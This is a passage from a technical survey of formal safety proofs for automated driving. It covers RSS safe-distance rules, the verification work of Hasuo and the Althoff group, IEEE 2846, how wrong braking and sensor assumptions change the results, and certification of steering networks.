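The article by Strauss and Mitsch appears to contain printing errors, so the original RSS formula is a safer starting point for anyone reusing the work. The article's safe-distance formula leaves out the square of the response time in one term. This makes no difference at one second, but at two seconds it makes the distance 4.5 metres too short. The limit on the front car during the proper response also lacks a minus sign. Taken literally, it would force a moving front car to *accelerate* at 8 m/s² or more whenever the gap was too small. Two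 cars starting just short of the safe distance at 20 m/s would then not collide, and the theorem about the minimal distance would be false. KeYmaera X presumably checked a correct version, since it accepted that theorem. But it checks only the file loaded into it, and errors can still occur when someone copies the formulas into an article.

### Oncoming cars and sideways movement

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that two cars driving towards each other in one lane don't collide if both follow RSS. Both cars must brake, and the invariant is that their stopping points have not crossed when both brake at the guaranteed rate. At 20 m/s each, this braking takes up 100 metres of the 175-metre safe distance. They model this case separately from one car following another in the same direction. A car switches between the two models while standing still, since it has to stop and change gear.

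A car drifting to the left can start drifting to the right without any such pause, so Strauss and Mitsch could not straightforwardly extend their invariants to sideways movement and left this to future research. Crisafulli and colleagues proved a sideways version in Isabelle the same year, for any number of cars side by side, each with its own limits on sideways acceleration. If a car is too close to a neighbour and moving towards it, it must brake that movement. If it is too close but not moving sideways, it must not start to move towards the neighbour. A car that is already moving away has no duty to that neighbour, which settles a point that the published RSS definition leaves unclear. The rule always leaves the car at least one permitted command, even between two close neighbours.

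They called the generalisation very complex, and the proof has 64 cases, nearly all of which need approximations of non-linear functions. If one adds two imaginary vehicles to represent the edges of a lane, the same theorem also shows that the cars stay in the lane.

They also complain that the RSS paper calls the sideways case straightforward without giving any details. This is overstated, because the paper defines a sideways safe distance and a proper response, although it gives no invariant. None of the Isabelle theorems covers the full multi-lane rule of RSS, under which a car responds in whichever direction became unsafe last. The sideways and following-distance theorems each treat one direction by itself.

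### Junctions

None of these proofs includes a junction, nor do two newer computer-checked proofs for neural controllers, one from 2025 in KeYmaera X and one from 2026 in Agda for a car in a crosswind.

Hasuo and colleagues have gone furthest towards junctions, using a program logic, a set of rules for deriving facts about a program from facts about its parts. A statement in their logic consists of a condition that holds before a manoeuvre, the manoeuvre itself, a condition that holds when it ends, and a safety condition that holds throughout. If one manoeuvre ends in a condition from which another may begin, the rules join the two statements into one about the whole sequence, so the researchers can verify a long plan one manoeuvre at a time.

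*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) presents this logic. Its main example is a car that has to cross other lanes and stop at a given place on the hard shoulder. Under ordinary RSS, the car responds to danger by braking. This avoids collisions, but it can leave the car stuck beside slower traffic until it has passed its stopping place. A rule for the whole manoeuvre can instead let the car accelerate and merge ahead of another vehicle, as long as the proof shows that it has room to do so. In simulations, Hasuo and colleagues used such rules to supervise an ordinary planner, and the car both avoided collisions and reached its goal.

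The group's *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the logic to junctions. A plan for one car is a sequence of phases, but two cars approaching a junction can go through their phases in many orders. The paper therefore represents the scenario as a graph of phases and the possible changes between them. An algorithm uses the graph to find a condition under which the control strategy is safe, whereas in KeYmaera X or Isabelle a person usually proposes the condition and the program checks the proof. In the group's experiments, the condition the algorithm found was safe and not excessively cautious.

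This goes further than the RSS paper, which does not write out the induction for junctions. It gives slightly weaker assurance than the Isabelle theorems because software does much of the calculation, whereas in Isabelle a small core checks every inference. Each result also applies only to the modelled layout and control strategy, so a junction with a different lane arrangement needs a new graph.

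## Assumptions about other road users

The proofs about following distance hold only if other drivers keep within certain limits, and every proof of safety in traffic needs assumptions of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car boxed in by its neighbours, which can do nothing if they close in. Even a cautious car will end up in this position on a motorway with more than two lanes, and it could rule that out only by not driving. Without assumptions about other drivers, no controller can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, however good its sensors and brakes, although it could still crash very rarely.

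### From collisions to responsibility

The law does not expect human drivers to avoid every crash either. Tort law imposes a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable from past accidents, and the standard changes over time. In practice a driver assumes other people won't do the worst things they could. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as a mathematical version of such assumptions.

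They want it to agree with how people understand the duty, to let the car drive normally, and to be simple enough that someone can prove a car obeys it. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would be careful, but it would block the road in dense traffic. RSS starts from five common-sense rules:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
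- Take care where you can't see.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The safe distances and proper responses turn these rules into conditions that a computer can check. A road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to respond properly beforehand, so several road users can be responsible for the same crash.

A car that always responds properly is therefore, by definition, never responsible for a collision. The result that needs proof is that when road users can all see each other, at least one of them must have broken the rules before any collision. Whether this matches the ordinary meaning of "responsible" depends on whether the rules are good. The stated aim of RSS, a car that never *causes* an accident, goes further than the definition, because a car can help cause a crash without breaking an RSS rule, for instance by braking hard for no reason in front of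 a tailgater.

### Right of way and pedestrians

In RSS, a green light gives a route priority over routes with a red light, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car that faces a red light and is stuck in the junction, if there is enough distance to do so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this principle "right of way is given, not taken". When a car can't tell which route another car will take, it has to respond properly for every possible route.

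Pedestrians get the same treatment with different numbers, and their priority depends on the place:

| Place | Who has priority | What the car may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Residential street | The pedestrian | She may set off in any direction, but will respond to the car and stop |
| Fast road with a pavement | The car | Nobody on the pavement will suddenly run into the road |
| Crossing with a traffic light | Whoever has the green light | If that is the car, a person waiting at the kerb will stay there |

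Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a pedestrian standing in a residential street has a response time of half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². She then covers at most 50 centimetres before she stops, so the car must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around her. The calculation assumes that she notices the car, whereas a child who keeps running would leave the circle within a second.

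The paper gives a distance of about 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h. Its own formula for cars gives only 5.2 metres with these numbers, and leaving out the division by twice the braking rate gives roughly 15. The mistake makes the distance more cautious.

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches at 50 km/h. With the example numbers from the worked proof, the car's worst-case stopping distance is 51 metres. If she steps out when the car is further away than that, it must brake. If she steps out when it is closer and it hits her, RSS does not hold the car responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car can approach the crossing at normal speed even though she is waiting there.

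### Hidden areas

A car can be in a dangerous situation without detecting it when a building, a parked bus or the car ahead blocks its view. The most careful policy would be to assume that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. Under that policy, a car at a junction beside a building could never pull out, since a fast enough car might always be coming.

RSS lets the car assume that no hidden road user is moving unreasonably fast. It defines "unreasonably fast" by setting limits on speed along and across the road for each position on the map, with higher limits for routes with priority. Every car must also respect these limits itself, because road users who can't see it may be relying on them.

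The choice of limits matters most for pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that a self-driving car can assume a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't step out in front of it. That assumption could easily be false near a school. Assuming that hidden pedestrians there may move faster would fix this, but the car would have to slow down beside every parked vehicle.

The car can also rule out a road user who could only have reached their position by breaking the rules. Ordinary following depends on this assumption. Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s and the front one hides a stationary car. RSS lets the rear driver assume that the front car is keeping its own safe distance, so the rear driver's safe distance is 62.6 metres. If the rear driver had to allow for the hidden car, that distance would be 87.6 metres.

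The rear car is allowed to assume that the car in front is following the rules. If the front car is breaking them and swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, the rear car may hit the stationary one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that nobody is clearly responsible for this crash. The rear car made a permitted assumption, the stationary car did nothing, and the front car, which broke the rules, was not in the crash.

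They also prove that if everyone obeys the rules for hidden areas, there are no collisions, a result they call "utopia". The proof considers two road users who can't see each other because a third is between them. The third responds properly to both, so the rules don't let the other two ignore either situation, and they behave as if they could see each other.

This argument requires the object in between to be a road user. In the paper's first example of a hidden area, the object is a building or a fence, which does not respond to other road users, so the published proof does not cover that example. The speed limits on hidden vehicles may be enough to repair the proof, but someone would have to write out that case.

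### The duty to evade

The rules described so far specify how a car must behave when other road users follow them too. RSS adds a duty for cases where someone breaks them. For example, when a car in the next lane keeps drifting over although it should have stopped, the car beside it must brake or move away if it can do so without causing another crash.

To decide this, the car extrapolates the other road user's present motion and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and ends in a situation that is no longer dangerous. The manoeuvre must begin with a command that respects the car's duties to everyone else, and it may never brake harder than 8 m/s², because the car behind relies on that limit.

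Sideways acceleration also has a limit, the same one RSS uses to calculate how far a neighbouring vehicle might drift during the response time. At the 0.2 m/s² used earlier, moving one metre sideways takes more than three seconds, which is too long in an emergency. A larger value would allow real swerves but require wider gaps between cars driving side by side.

The duty better protects a pedestrian who steps out against a red light. If the car responds within a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop from 50 km/h in 26 metres. So if she steps out 40 metres ahead, the car must stop, even though it would not be responsible for hitting her under the basic rules.

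At 24 metres, however, the car can't stop in time. If it also has no room to swerve, no manoeuvre avoids the collision, and the duty, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define it, no longer applies. RSS then permits the car to brake but does not require it, even though the same braking would cut the speed at impact from 50 to about 20 km/h, which could decide whether she survives.

### What the theorems promise in real traffic

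Hasuo distinguishes two requirements for each RSS rule. The safety requirement is that the car does not collide if it responds properly and other road users act responsibly. The responsibility requirement is that the car itself acts responsibly, so that others can rely on it. He proves the first as a theorem for one car following another. He argues for the second only informally, because the five common-sense rules are written in plain language, not as formulas.

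It is easy to slide from these conditional statements to claims about actual roads, so it helps to set them side by side:

| Claim | What it depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A car that complies never hits the car in front | The front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s² and does not reverse | Proved, and checked by computer |
| If everyone complies, nobody collides | Every road user follows every rule at all times | Proved on paper for roads with several lanes, with steps missing for junctions and hidden areas |
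| A car that complies is never responsible | The definition of "responsible" | True by definition |
| Cars that comply crash less often than human drivers | How often other people comply, and what happens when they don't | Not a theorem, needs evidence from traffic |

Hasuo does not expect RSS to end crashes, but he thinks it remains useful when they happen because it shows who broke the rules. It is currently unclear where a manufacturer's responsibility ends, and he argues that the risk of unexpected liability could hold back automated driving. Clear liability would primarily benefit manufacturers, but passengers and pedestrians would gain indirectly if it brought safer cars onto the road sooner.

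### Predicting everything the law allows

Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich also promises only that the car won't cause accidents. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, point out that a probability distribution over other people's movements can give the chance of a collision but can't prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free. Their software instead predicts a set that covers every place another road user could legally reach. The set is an over-approximation, so it may also include places the road user can't reach. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, proved a version of this prediction correct in Isabelle.

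Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, builds a safety layer on these predictions. Another program, which may be a neural network, proposes a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at each point. The layer then takes four steps:

1. It predicts the legally reachable areas for every road user nearby, and enlarges them to allow for measurement errors.
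2. It works out a set of states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, for example by stopping behind the vehicle ahead. This set deliberately errs on the small side.
3. It finds the last moment at which the proposed trajectory is still in that set.
4. It plans a fail-safe trajectory from that moment on, which brakes or swerves, stays out of all the predicted areas and ends in a state that is safe for good.

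If all this succeeds, the car may follow the proposal up to that last moment. If the next proposal fails the check, the car continues with the last verified one and then takes its fail-safe trajectory. That trajectory is still valid because the earlier prediction allowed for everything other road users could legally do in the meantime. The car never has to find an escape during an emergency, because each round of checking preserves the invariant that it has a verified fail-safe trajectory.

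Pek and Althoff explain that earlier checks of this kind weren't ready for use because they were too slow for software that replans 20 times a second or more, they could guarantee safety only for a limited time, and many of them rejected a plan without supplying another. Koschi and Althoff (2020) add "phantom" vehicles where the sensors can't see, and require the car to stay clear of the areas these vehicles are predicted to occupy as well.

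RSS checks the gap between vehicles against a formula, while the Munich method searches the actual map for a complete escape route. The search takes more computing, but it can find a swerve that a braking rule would miss. Both methods exclude some physically possible behaviour by other road users. The Munich method excludes behaviour that breaks traffic law as the group has formalised it, so its guarantee lapses when another road user breaks that law.

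### Tests on a track and in Munich traffic

Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published the method in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020). In TUM's 2020 press release, Althoff said that simulations based on everyday traffic had shown that the module prevents accidents without reducing driving performance. Pek's dissertation describes the tests in detail.

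On 13 and 14 August 2018, Pek ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series on a fenced test site near Munich, in weather from heavy rain to sunshine and at up to 54 km/h. The obstacles on the track were foam cars and pedestrians. Moving cars and pedestrians were simulated and added to the car's model of its surroundings. In some runs, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The safety layer took over in time, by braking or by swerving with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.8 m/s². Pek reports that the car remained safe throughout.

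These runs are good evidence that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, but weaker evidence about how other people behave, because Pek scripted their behaviour. In the pedestrian tests, he timed the simulated person's step into the road so that the car would have to swerve rather than brake.

To test the software in more realistic traffic, Pek recorded three situations around Munich and ran the software on the recordings. In one, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane, the layer rejected the plan to turn for three seconds, until a cyclist had passed, and then let the car turn ahead of the oncoming vehicles. In another, a man looking at his phone walked along the pavement and then crossed the road in front of the car. The group's version of the law forbids pedestrians to cross in front of approaching vehicles, so with that rule in place the prediction would have left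 out his crossing. Pek removed the rule for this man in advance and suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions. The proof does not cover that module, and if the module fails to recognise someone who is about to cross illegally, the prediction for that person will be wrong.

A further study measured how often the layer would interfere in normal driving. On 13 March 2019 a human driver made four trips along a 17-kilometre route between Munich and Unterschleißheim in commuter traffic. The software later treated the driver's steering and acceleration at each moment as a plan to continue in the same way for six seconds. Pek analysed the trip with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes. Of 6,157 checks, 101 failed, or 1.6 per cent:

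| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified, according to Pek |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Large uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The optimisation software failed to find a solution | 14 | No |
| A vehicle left the mapped road to park | 7 | No |

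The layer was not very intrusive, although more than half of its interventions were unnecessary. The largest group occurred because the software had no right-of-way rules and so predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the vehicle's path.

Pek also reports that the layer never passed an unsafe situation as safe. This follows from his definition of "safe" as safe according to the legal specification. The result does not measure how often people in Munich do things that the specification rules out.

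Later work on other kinds of controller also makes safety conditional on assumptions. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) presents a controller for city driving that should never collide with other road users, under assumptions that the paper calls verifiable. In the paper's simulations, safety could break down even in trivial traffic situations.

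### Which behaviour counts as foreseeable

Every method needs numbers for what other road users might do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, and Pek wants policymakers, manufacturers and transport companies to agree on a legal specification. Without one, he based his assumed top speed for pedestrians on ISO 13855, a standard for keeping workers safe around factory machines.

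The engineering association IEEE addressed part of this problem with IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes it as a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. Developers must consider these assumptions when they build a safety model such as RSS, and the standard offers ways to check that a model does so. It does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states on the working group's page that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

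The standard specifies which assumptions a developer has to consider but not their values. If a developer assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance for two cars at 20 m/s shrinks from 62.6 to 54.3 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car can hit it at up to 29 km/h. A companion document, IEEE (2024), recommends ways to find suitable values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops and validate the choice.

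IEEE 2846 remains in force. Amendment 2846a adds scenarios and types of road user. It appeared as an approved draft in May 2026, and IEEE (2026) planned to publish the final version that summer. The working group scheduled an open workshop for July 2026 to collect proposals for its next projects.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious complaint about RSS is that people in traffic want to avoid injury and care about blame only afterwards. A pedestrian who crosses against the light has made a mistake, but hardly anyone thinks this makes her injury acceptable. The usual reply is that no car can guarantee freedom from collisions, so a proof has to establish something else. This explains why the theorem is about responsibility, but it doesn't show that avoiding blame is enough. The duty to evade narrows the gap between avoiding blame and avoiding injury. A further duty to reduce the force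 of an unavoidable crash would narrow it more, and the impossibility argument doesn't rule that out.

A vehicle that is not to blame for a collision can still cause further harm. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the taxi would probably not be responsible under RSS for hitting a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, but it then dragged her along the street.

Other critics point out that people often break the rules, so a theorem that assumes good behaviour covers too little. The Munich study supports them, since even a driver who knew that the software would assess the drive followed too closely in 26 checks, though these add up to less than six seconds of a 21-minute trip. That total doesn't show whether anyone breaks a rule at a moment when the car's safety depends on their keeping it, which is what matters for the theorem.

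A defender can reply that the assumptions don't have to match the law. IEEE's word "foreseeable" helps here because illegal behaviour can be foreseeable. For example, a model can allow for hidden cars driving 20 km/h over the limit. Each such allowance makes the proof cover more real situations but also makes the car more hesitant. Mathematics alone isn't enough to decide how much illegal behaviour to allow for, but data on how often it happens would help.

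The third objection is that a car may take risks because somebody else has the duty to prevent the crash. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examined this with a logic of obligations. Ordinary logic suits obligations badly because whatever is necessarily true is true, whereas people often fail to do what they ought to. In the logic of obligations, a car can choose among actions, and one action is better than another only if it is better whatever the other cars do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated part of RSS into this logic and derived that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident, which they regard as a reason to refine RSS.

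A simple case, not taken from their derivation, shows how this could happen. Two cars drive at 20 m/s, 15 metres apart, and traffic ahead and on both sides keeps the front car from widening the gap. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason. Even if the driver behind takes only a second to react and brakes just as hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of 29 km/h. Under RSS, the rear driver is responsible for following too closely, and the front car has broken no rule. The duty to evade doesn't apply, since the front car had no way to restore a safe gap.

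The RSS theorem applies equally to a car whose planning software brakes without a reason. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would answer that the ordinary planner, which also aims for a comfortable ride, would never brake like this. That is probably true of a well-designed planner, but then the planner is preventing the crash, rather than the RSS rules.

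## Assumptions about brakes, road surface and sensors

The safe distance depends on the car's own brakes, the road under both cars and the sensors' measurements, as well as on the assumed limits on other drivers. A wrong assumption about the brakes, road or sensors can cause a crash even when everybody follows the rules.

### What a wrong number does

In the worked example, two cars drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 62.6 metres, and in the worst case the rear car stops just as it touches the front car. Each row of this table changes one number and keeps the gap and the other worst-case values the same.

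| Wrong number | Assumed | Actual | Speed at impact | Gap that would have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear car's braking | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 11.5 m/s (41 km/h) | 84.7 m |
| Front car's braking | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) | 67.6 m |
| Response time | 1 s | 1.5 s | 12.9 m/s (46 km/h) | 83.4 m |
| Front car's speed | 20 m/s | 18 m/s | 6.2 m/s (22 km/h) | 67.4 m |

If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it still covers 21.5 metres during its response time and speeds up to 23 m/s. That leaves 66.1 metres to the place where the front car has stopped, which is exactly enough to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². At 3 m/s², it hits the front car at √(23² − 2 × 3 × 66.1) ≈ 11.5 m/s.

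A front car that brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 stops 5 metres sooner, and the car behind hits it at 6.3 m/s. Impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall in following distance, so the first few metres of shortfall add the most speed.

Real cars are rarely in the worst case. If the rear car with weak brakes had held its speed during the response time, it would have needed 86.7 metres to stop and had 87.6 metres available. Caution in one assumption can hide an error in another. A car with a wrong braking value could drive for years without a crash, so a crash-free record is poor evidence that the value is right.

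### Safe numbers and moving traffic

More cautious assumed values would leave fewer real situations outside the model, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such values can also make the car drive so defensively that traffic can't flow.

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. With 5-metre cars travelling at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,070 cars an hour at gaps of 62.6 metres, compared with 1,600 under the two-second rule. If an engineer allows for a rear car that brakes at 3 m/s² and takes 1.5 seconds to respond, and for a front car that can stop instantly, the gap grows to 133 metres and the lane carries about 520 cars an hour.

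Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different values for robots and people, since a robot usually responds faster and brakes more effectively. They also allow different values for wet roads, ice and snow. This helps, but the car then has to determine which values apply.

### Slopes, bends and ice

Koopman and colleagues examined what determines these numbers on a real road. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the study and employed one of its three authors, so it was not hostile criticism from outside.

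A car can brake only as hard as its tyres' grip allows, which depends on the friction between tyre and road and on how hard the car presses on the road. Suppose a wet road gives a car just enough grip to brake at 4 m/s² on the level. On a road that falls by 10 per cent, the same grip slows the car at only 3 m/s², the value in the table's first row, because gravity pulls the car forward. The front car also loses some braking, but that reduces the required gap by less than 4 metres. On a dry road the car could probably brake harder, especially if 4 m/s² is only its comfortable rate, as Hasuo reads it.

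Cornering also uses up grip. At 20 m/s, a car with 4 m/s² of grip has about 3.5 m/s² left for braking in a bend of 200 metres radius, and none in a bend of 100 metres radius.

The front car's braking is even harder to estimate, because the car behind can't inspect it. Most cars are not designed to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some tyres grip better than that, and owners fit stronger brakes. Koopman and colleagues conclude that any particular limit might hold most of the time but perhaps not always. The rear car's own brakes may fade when hot or work badly after it drives through a puddle. Even an accurate friction value for the road as a whole can be misleading. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the rear car, slightly to one side, brakes on ice.

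Conditions can also change during braking. Koopman and colleagues describe a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides through the valley and up the other side. The rear car, far behind, starts down on dry road, then reaches the ice and slides. The front car then slides back down into the rear car. Their less extreme examples include a boulder falling in front of the lead car and a lorry spilling its load of slime eels.

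No single gap between cars suits all braking conditions. In one calculation, two cars travel at 25 m/s and the response time is half a second. A gap of 40.5 metres is enough if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g. If the rear car is on ice and is guaranteed only 0.05 g of braking, it needs 695 metres, or 727 if there is no limit on the front car's braking.

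Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the conditions a car is built for, which the industry calls its operational design domain (ODD), into many small sets called micro-ODDs. Flat dry road could be one set and icy hills another. Each set has strict bounds on braking and other quantities, so engineers can prove RSS safe within it. Separate software uses weather data, maps and prior expectations to decide which set applies. For example, it might switch to the ice set before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if no sensor has detected ice.

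Koopman and colleagues concede that this might seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere, but argue that it makes the uncertainty easier to manage. That seems fair, because a car can test its brakes or read a thermometer but cannot examine every possible road at once. The proof still depends on choosing the right set of assumptions. If the car keeps the dry-road gap of 40.5 metres on a road where it can brake at only 0.3 g, in the worst case it hits the car in front at 18.7 m/s (67 km/h). Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics for choosing between sets to future work.

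Realistic numbers can also come from recorded traffic. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a system that forecasts where nearby vehicles will go. It infers limits on acceleration, braking and sideways movement from the vehicles' recorded paths, because these limits vary with weather, vehicle and driving style. For motorways it uses a fixed response time of 0.8 seconds, which alone would shorten the baseline gap from 62.6 to 54.7 metres.

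Fitted values suit a forecast but are risky in a safety proof, which must account for how hard a driver might brake in an emergency, because recordings mostly contain ordinary driving. If the hardest braking in a recording were 4 m/s², the formula would allow a gap of 37.6 metres. If the front car then braked at 8 m/s², the result could be an impact at 14 m/s. *SafeCast* aims to make the model less conservative, which here means no longer covering some of the worst case.

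### Three sensors and a vote

The calculation so far assumes that the car knows the gap exactly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a 10 per cent error feasible for a vehicle 150 metres away. The same percentage at 62.6 metres is 6.3 metres, enough for an impact at 7 m/s. If the error never exceeds 10 per cent, the model can allow for it by requiring a measured gap of at least 68.9 metres.

A margin does not help when the sensors miss a vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call it a *miss* when the software classifies a dangerous situation as safe, and a *ghost* when it classifies a safe situation as dangerous. A ghost can also cause a crash, because the car may brake hard for no reason with another car behind it.

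Their target for such mistakes is again 10⁻⁹ per hour, and testing it directly would take about 10⁹ hours of recordings, which is a year's recordings from 3.3 million cars. They propose instead to build three sensing subsystems on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar, and to decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous.

Let *p* be the chance per hour that one subsystem misses a danger. The vote fails only if at least two subsystems miss it at the same time. If their failures are independent, the chance for any pair is *p*², and there are three pairs. Ghosts add the same amount again, so the total is at most

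`6·c·p²`

The factor *c* allows for some dependence between the subsystems and equals 1 if they are independent. In that case the target requires *p* to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake in 77,000 hours, which is why the paper's figure is about 10⁵ hours of data. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 230,000 hours without a mistake, which is still a tiny fraction of 10⁹ hours.

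### Whether sensors fail independently

The saving depends on *c* being small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite weakness. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but in different ways, since a camera tends to miss objects and a lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there.

This is plausible for weather, but it leaves out other shared causes, such as a strange object that no subsystem recognises or an error in a map that several of them use. If one miss in a hundred has a cause that also makes a second subsystem fail, and the same holds for ghosts, the total is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 800 times the target. That is close to the rate of fatal accidents among human drivers, which Mobileye puts at 10⁻⁶ per hour, although not every sensing mistake would kill someone.

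With that much dependence, a given pair of subsystems would miss a danger together about once in eight million hours. The 10⁵ hours of recordings would therefore be very unlikely to contain a joint failure, just as they would be if the subsystems were independent.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...*, reach a similar result for camera images. Testing a perception system directly would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two fully independent subsystems would reduce the number of images to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors raises it to about 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so the redundancy no longer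 reduces the data needed.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how strongly the errors of two neural networks were correlated. For pairs trained to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.74. Giving the networks different designs hardly changed the correlation. Training them on separate images lowered it from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, but also made the networks less accurate. Special training could bring the correlation to zero, but this also reduced accuracy. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent.

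These were toy problems with error rates of 9 per cent or more, and Gottschalk and colleagues say the findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. Real sensors may do much better. The calculation about data is the more serious objection because it holds for any sensors. Unless engineers can use the physics of the sensors to show that the sensors' errors are independent, confirming this will take the same data that the vote was supposed to make unnecessary.

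### Proofs that include a neural network

Perception software mostly consists of neural networks, which have no readable rules to reason about. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) said that existing methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception. One workaround is to prove only a limit on the network's output, as in the Agda proof about the car in a crosswind. Newer work applies the same idea to camera images.

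In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues studied small networks that use a camera image to steer a simulated car travelling at a constant 20 miles per hour. They trained two networks for a motorway and two for a city road. In each pair, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun.

For each of many positions on the road, they rendered a clear image and a disturbed one, such as the same view in fog. They then defined a whole family of images between the two:

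`image(s) = clear + s · (disturbed − clear),  0 ≤ s ≤ 1`

Bound propagation takes a range of values for *s*, carries it through the network's layers and returns a range that contains every possible steering output, though it may be wider than the true range. Wide input ranges give loose results, so Ghalan and colleagues split the range of *s* into 16 pieces at each position.

They still needed a limit on the steering error. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16 metres, which leaves 67 centimetres on each side. By their formula, a car with a constant steering error of 0.84 degrees crosses that margin in 1.85 seconds. They fitted the 1.85 seconds to simulated motorway drives and reused it for the city road. A network passes if its steering in fog differs from its steering in clear weather by no more than 0.84 degrees on average over the lap, even if the strength of the fog is different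 at every position.

The table compares the results with the simulated drives:

| Road | Training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Clear only | Certified, stayed in lane | Refused, left lane | Refused, left lane |
| Motorway | All four conditions | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |
| City | Clear only | Refused, left lane | Refused, left lane | Refused, left lane |
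| City | All four conditions | Refused, stayed in lane | Refused, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |

The networks also received certificates for clear weather, but as Ghalan and colleagues say, these are vacuous, because the method measures every deviation from the clear image. The two refusals for networks that drove well make sense, because fog or darkness that varies from one position to the next could push the average error past the limit, but no single drive in the simulator has such weather.

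Ghalan and colleagues proved a bound on the average error, which does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. An error five times the limit at two of the city road's 133 positions would raise the average by only 7.5 per cent of the limit. Yet by their formula, an error of that size lasting 1.85 seconds would carry the car more than 3 metres sideways. They tried testing the single worst image instead, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly.

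On the city road, the average error of the network trained in clear conditions was 0.69 of the limit in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun. The car should therefore have passed both tests, but it left the lane in both. Ghalan and colleagues' explanation is that the calculated error exceeds the limit in weaker fog and sun, but the cars drove in full fog and sun, where it did not. Only one city network was certified, for low sun, and its car came within rounding of the lane's edge. The bounds are proven for the networks, but inferring safe driving from them relies on a rule of thumb that has worked in most of a dozen simulated cases.

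*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses proof where possible and relies on tests and stated assumptions for the rest. Its example is an emergency brake that has to keep a car at a distance from the one in front. The software uses the median of readings from a radar that can fail on narrow vehicles, a laser that can fail in rain and snow, and a camera with no guarantees.

If the radar and laser readings are each within a metre of the true distance, the median of the radar, laser and camera readings is too, whatever the camera reports, because at least two of the three lie in that range. Vin and colleagues proved a statement of this kind in the proof assistant Lean, and also proved that the controller always brakes when the measured gap is too small. They assumed that the sensor makers' guarantees hold and that full braking slows the car as expected in at least 99 per cent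 of cases. The guarantees covered 35 per cent of the simulated situations, so only the other 65 per cent needed testing.

After eight hours of simulation, the combined method showed with 99.8 per cent confidence that the brake keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of situations. Testing the whole system for the same time gave 91.55 per cent. The combined method gave a higher figure in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours.

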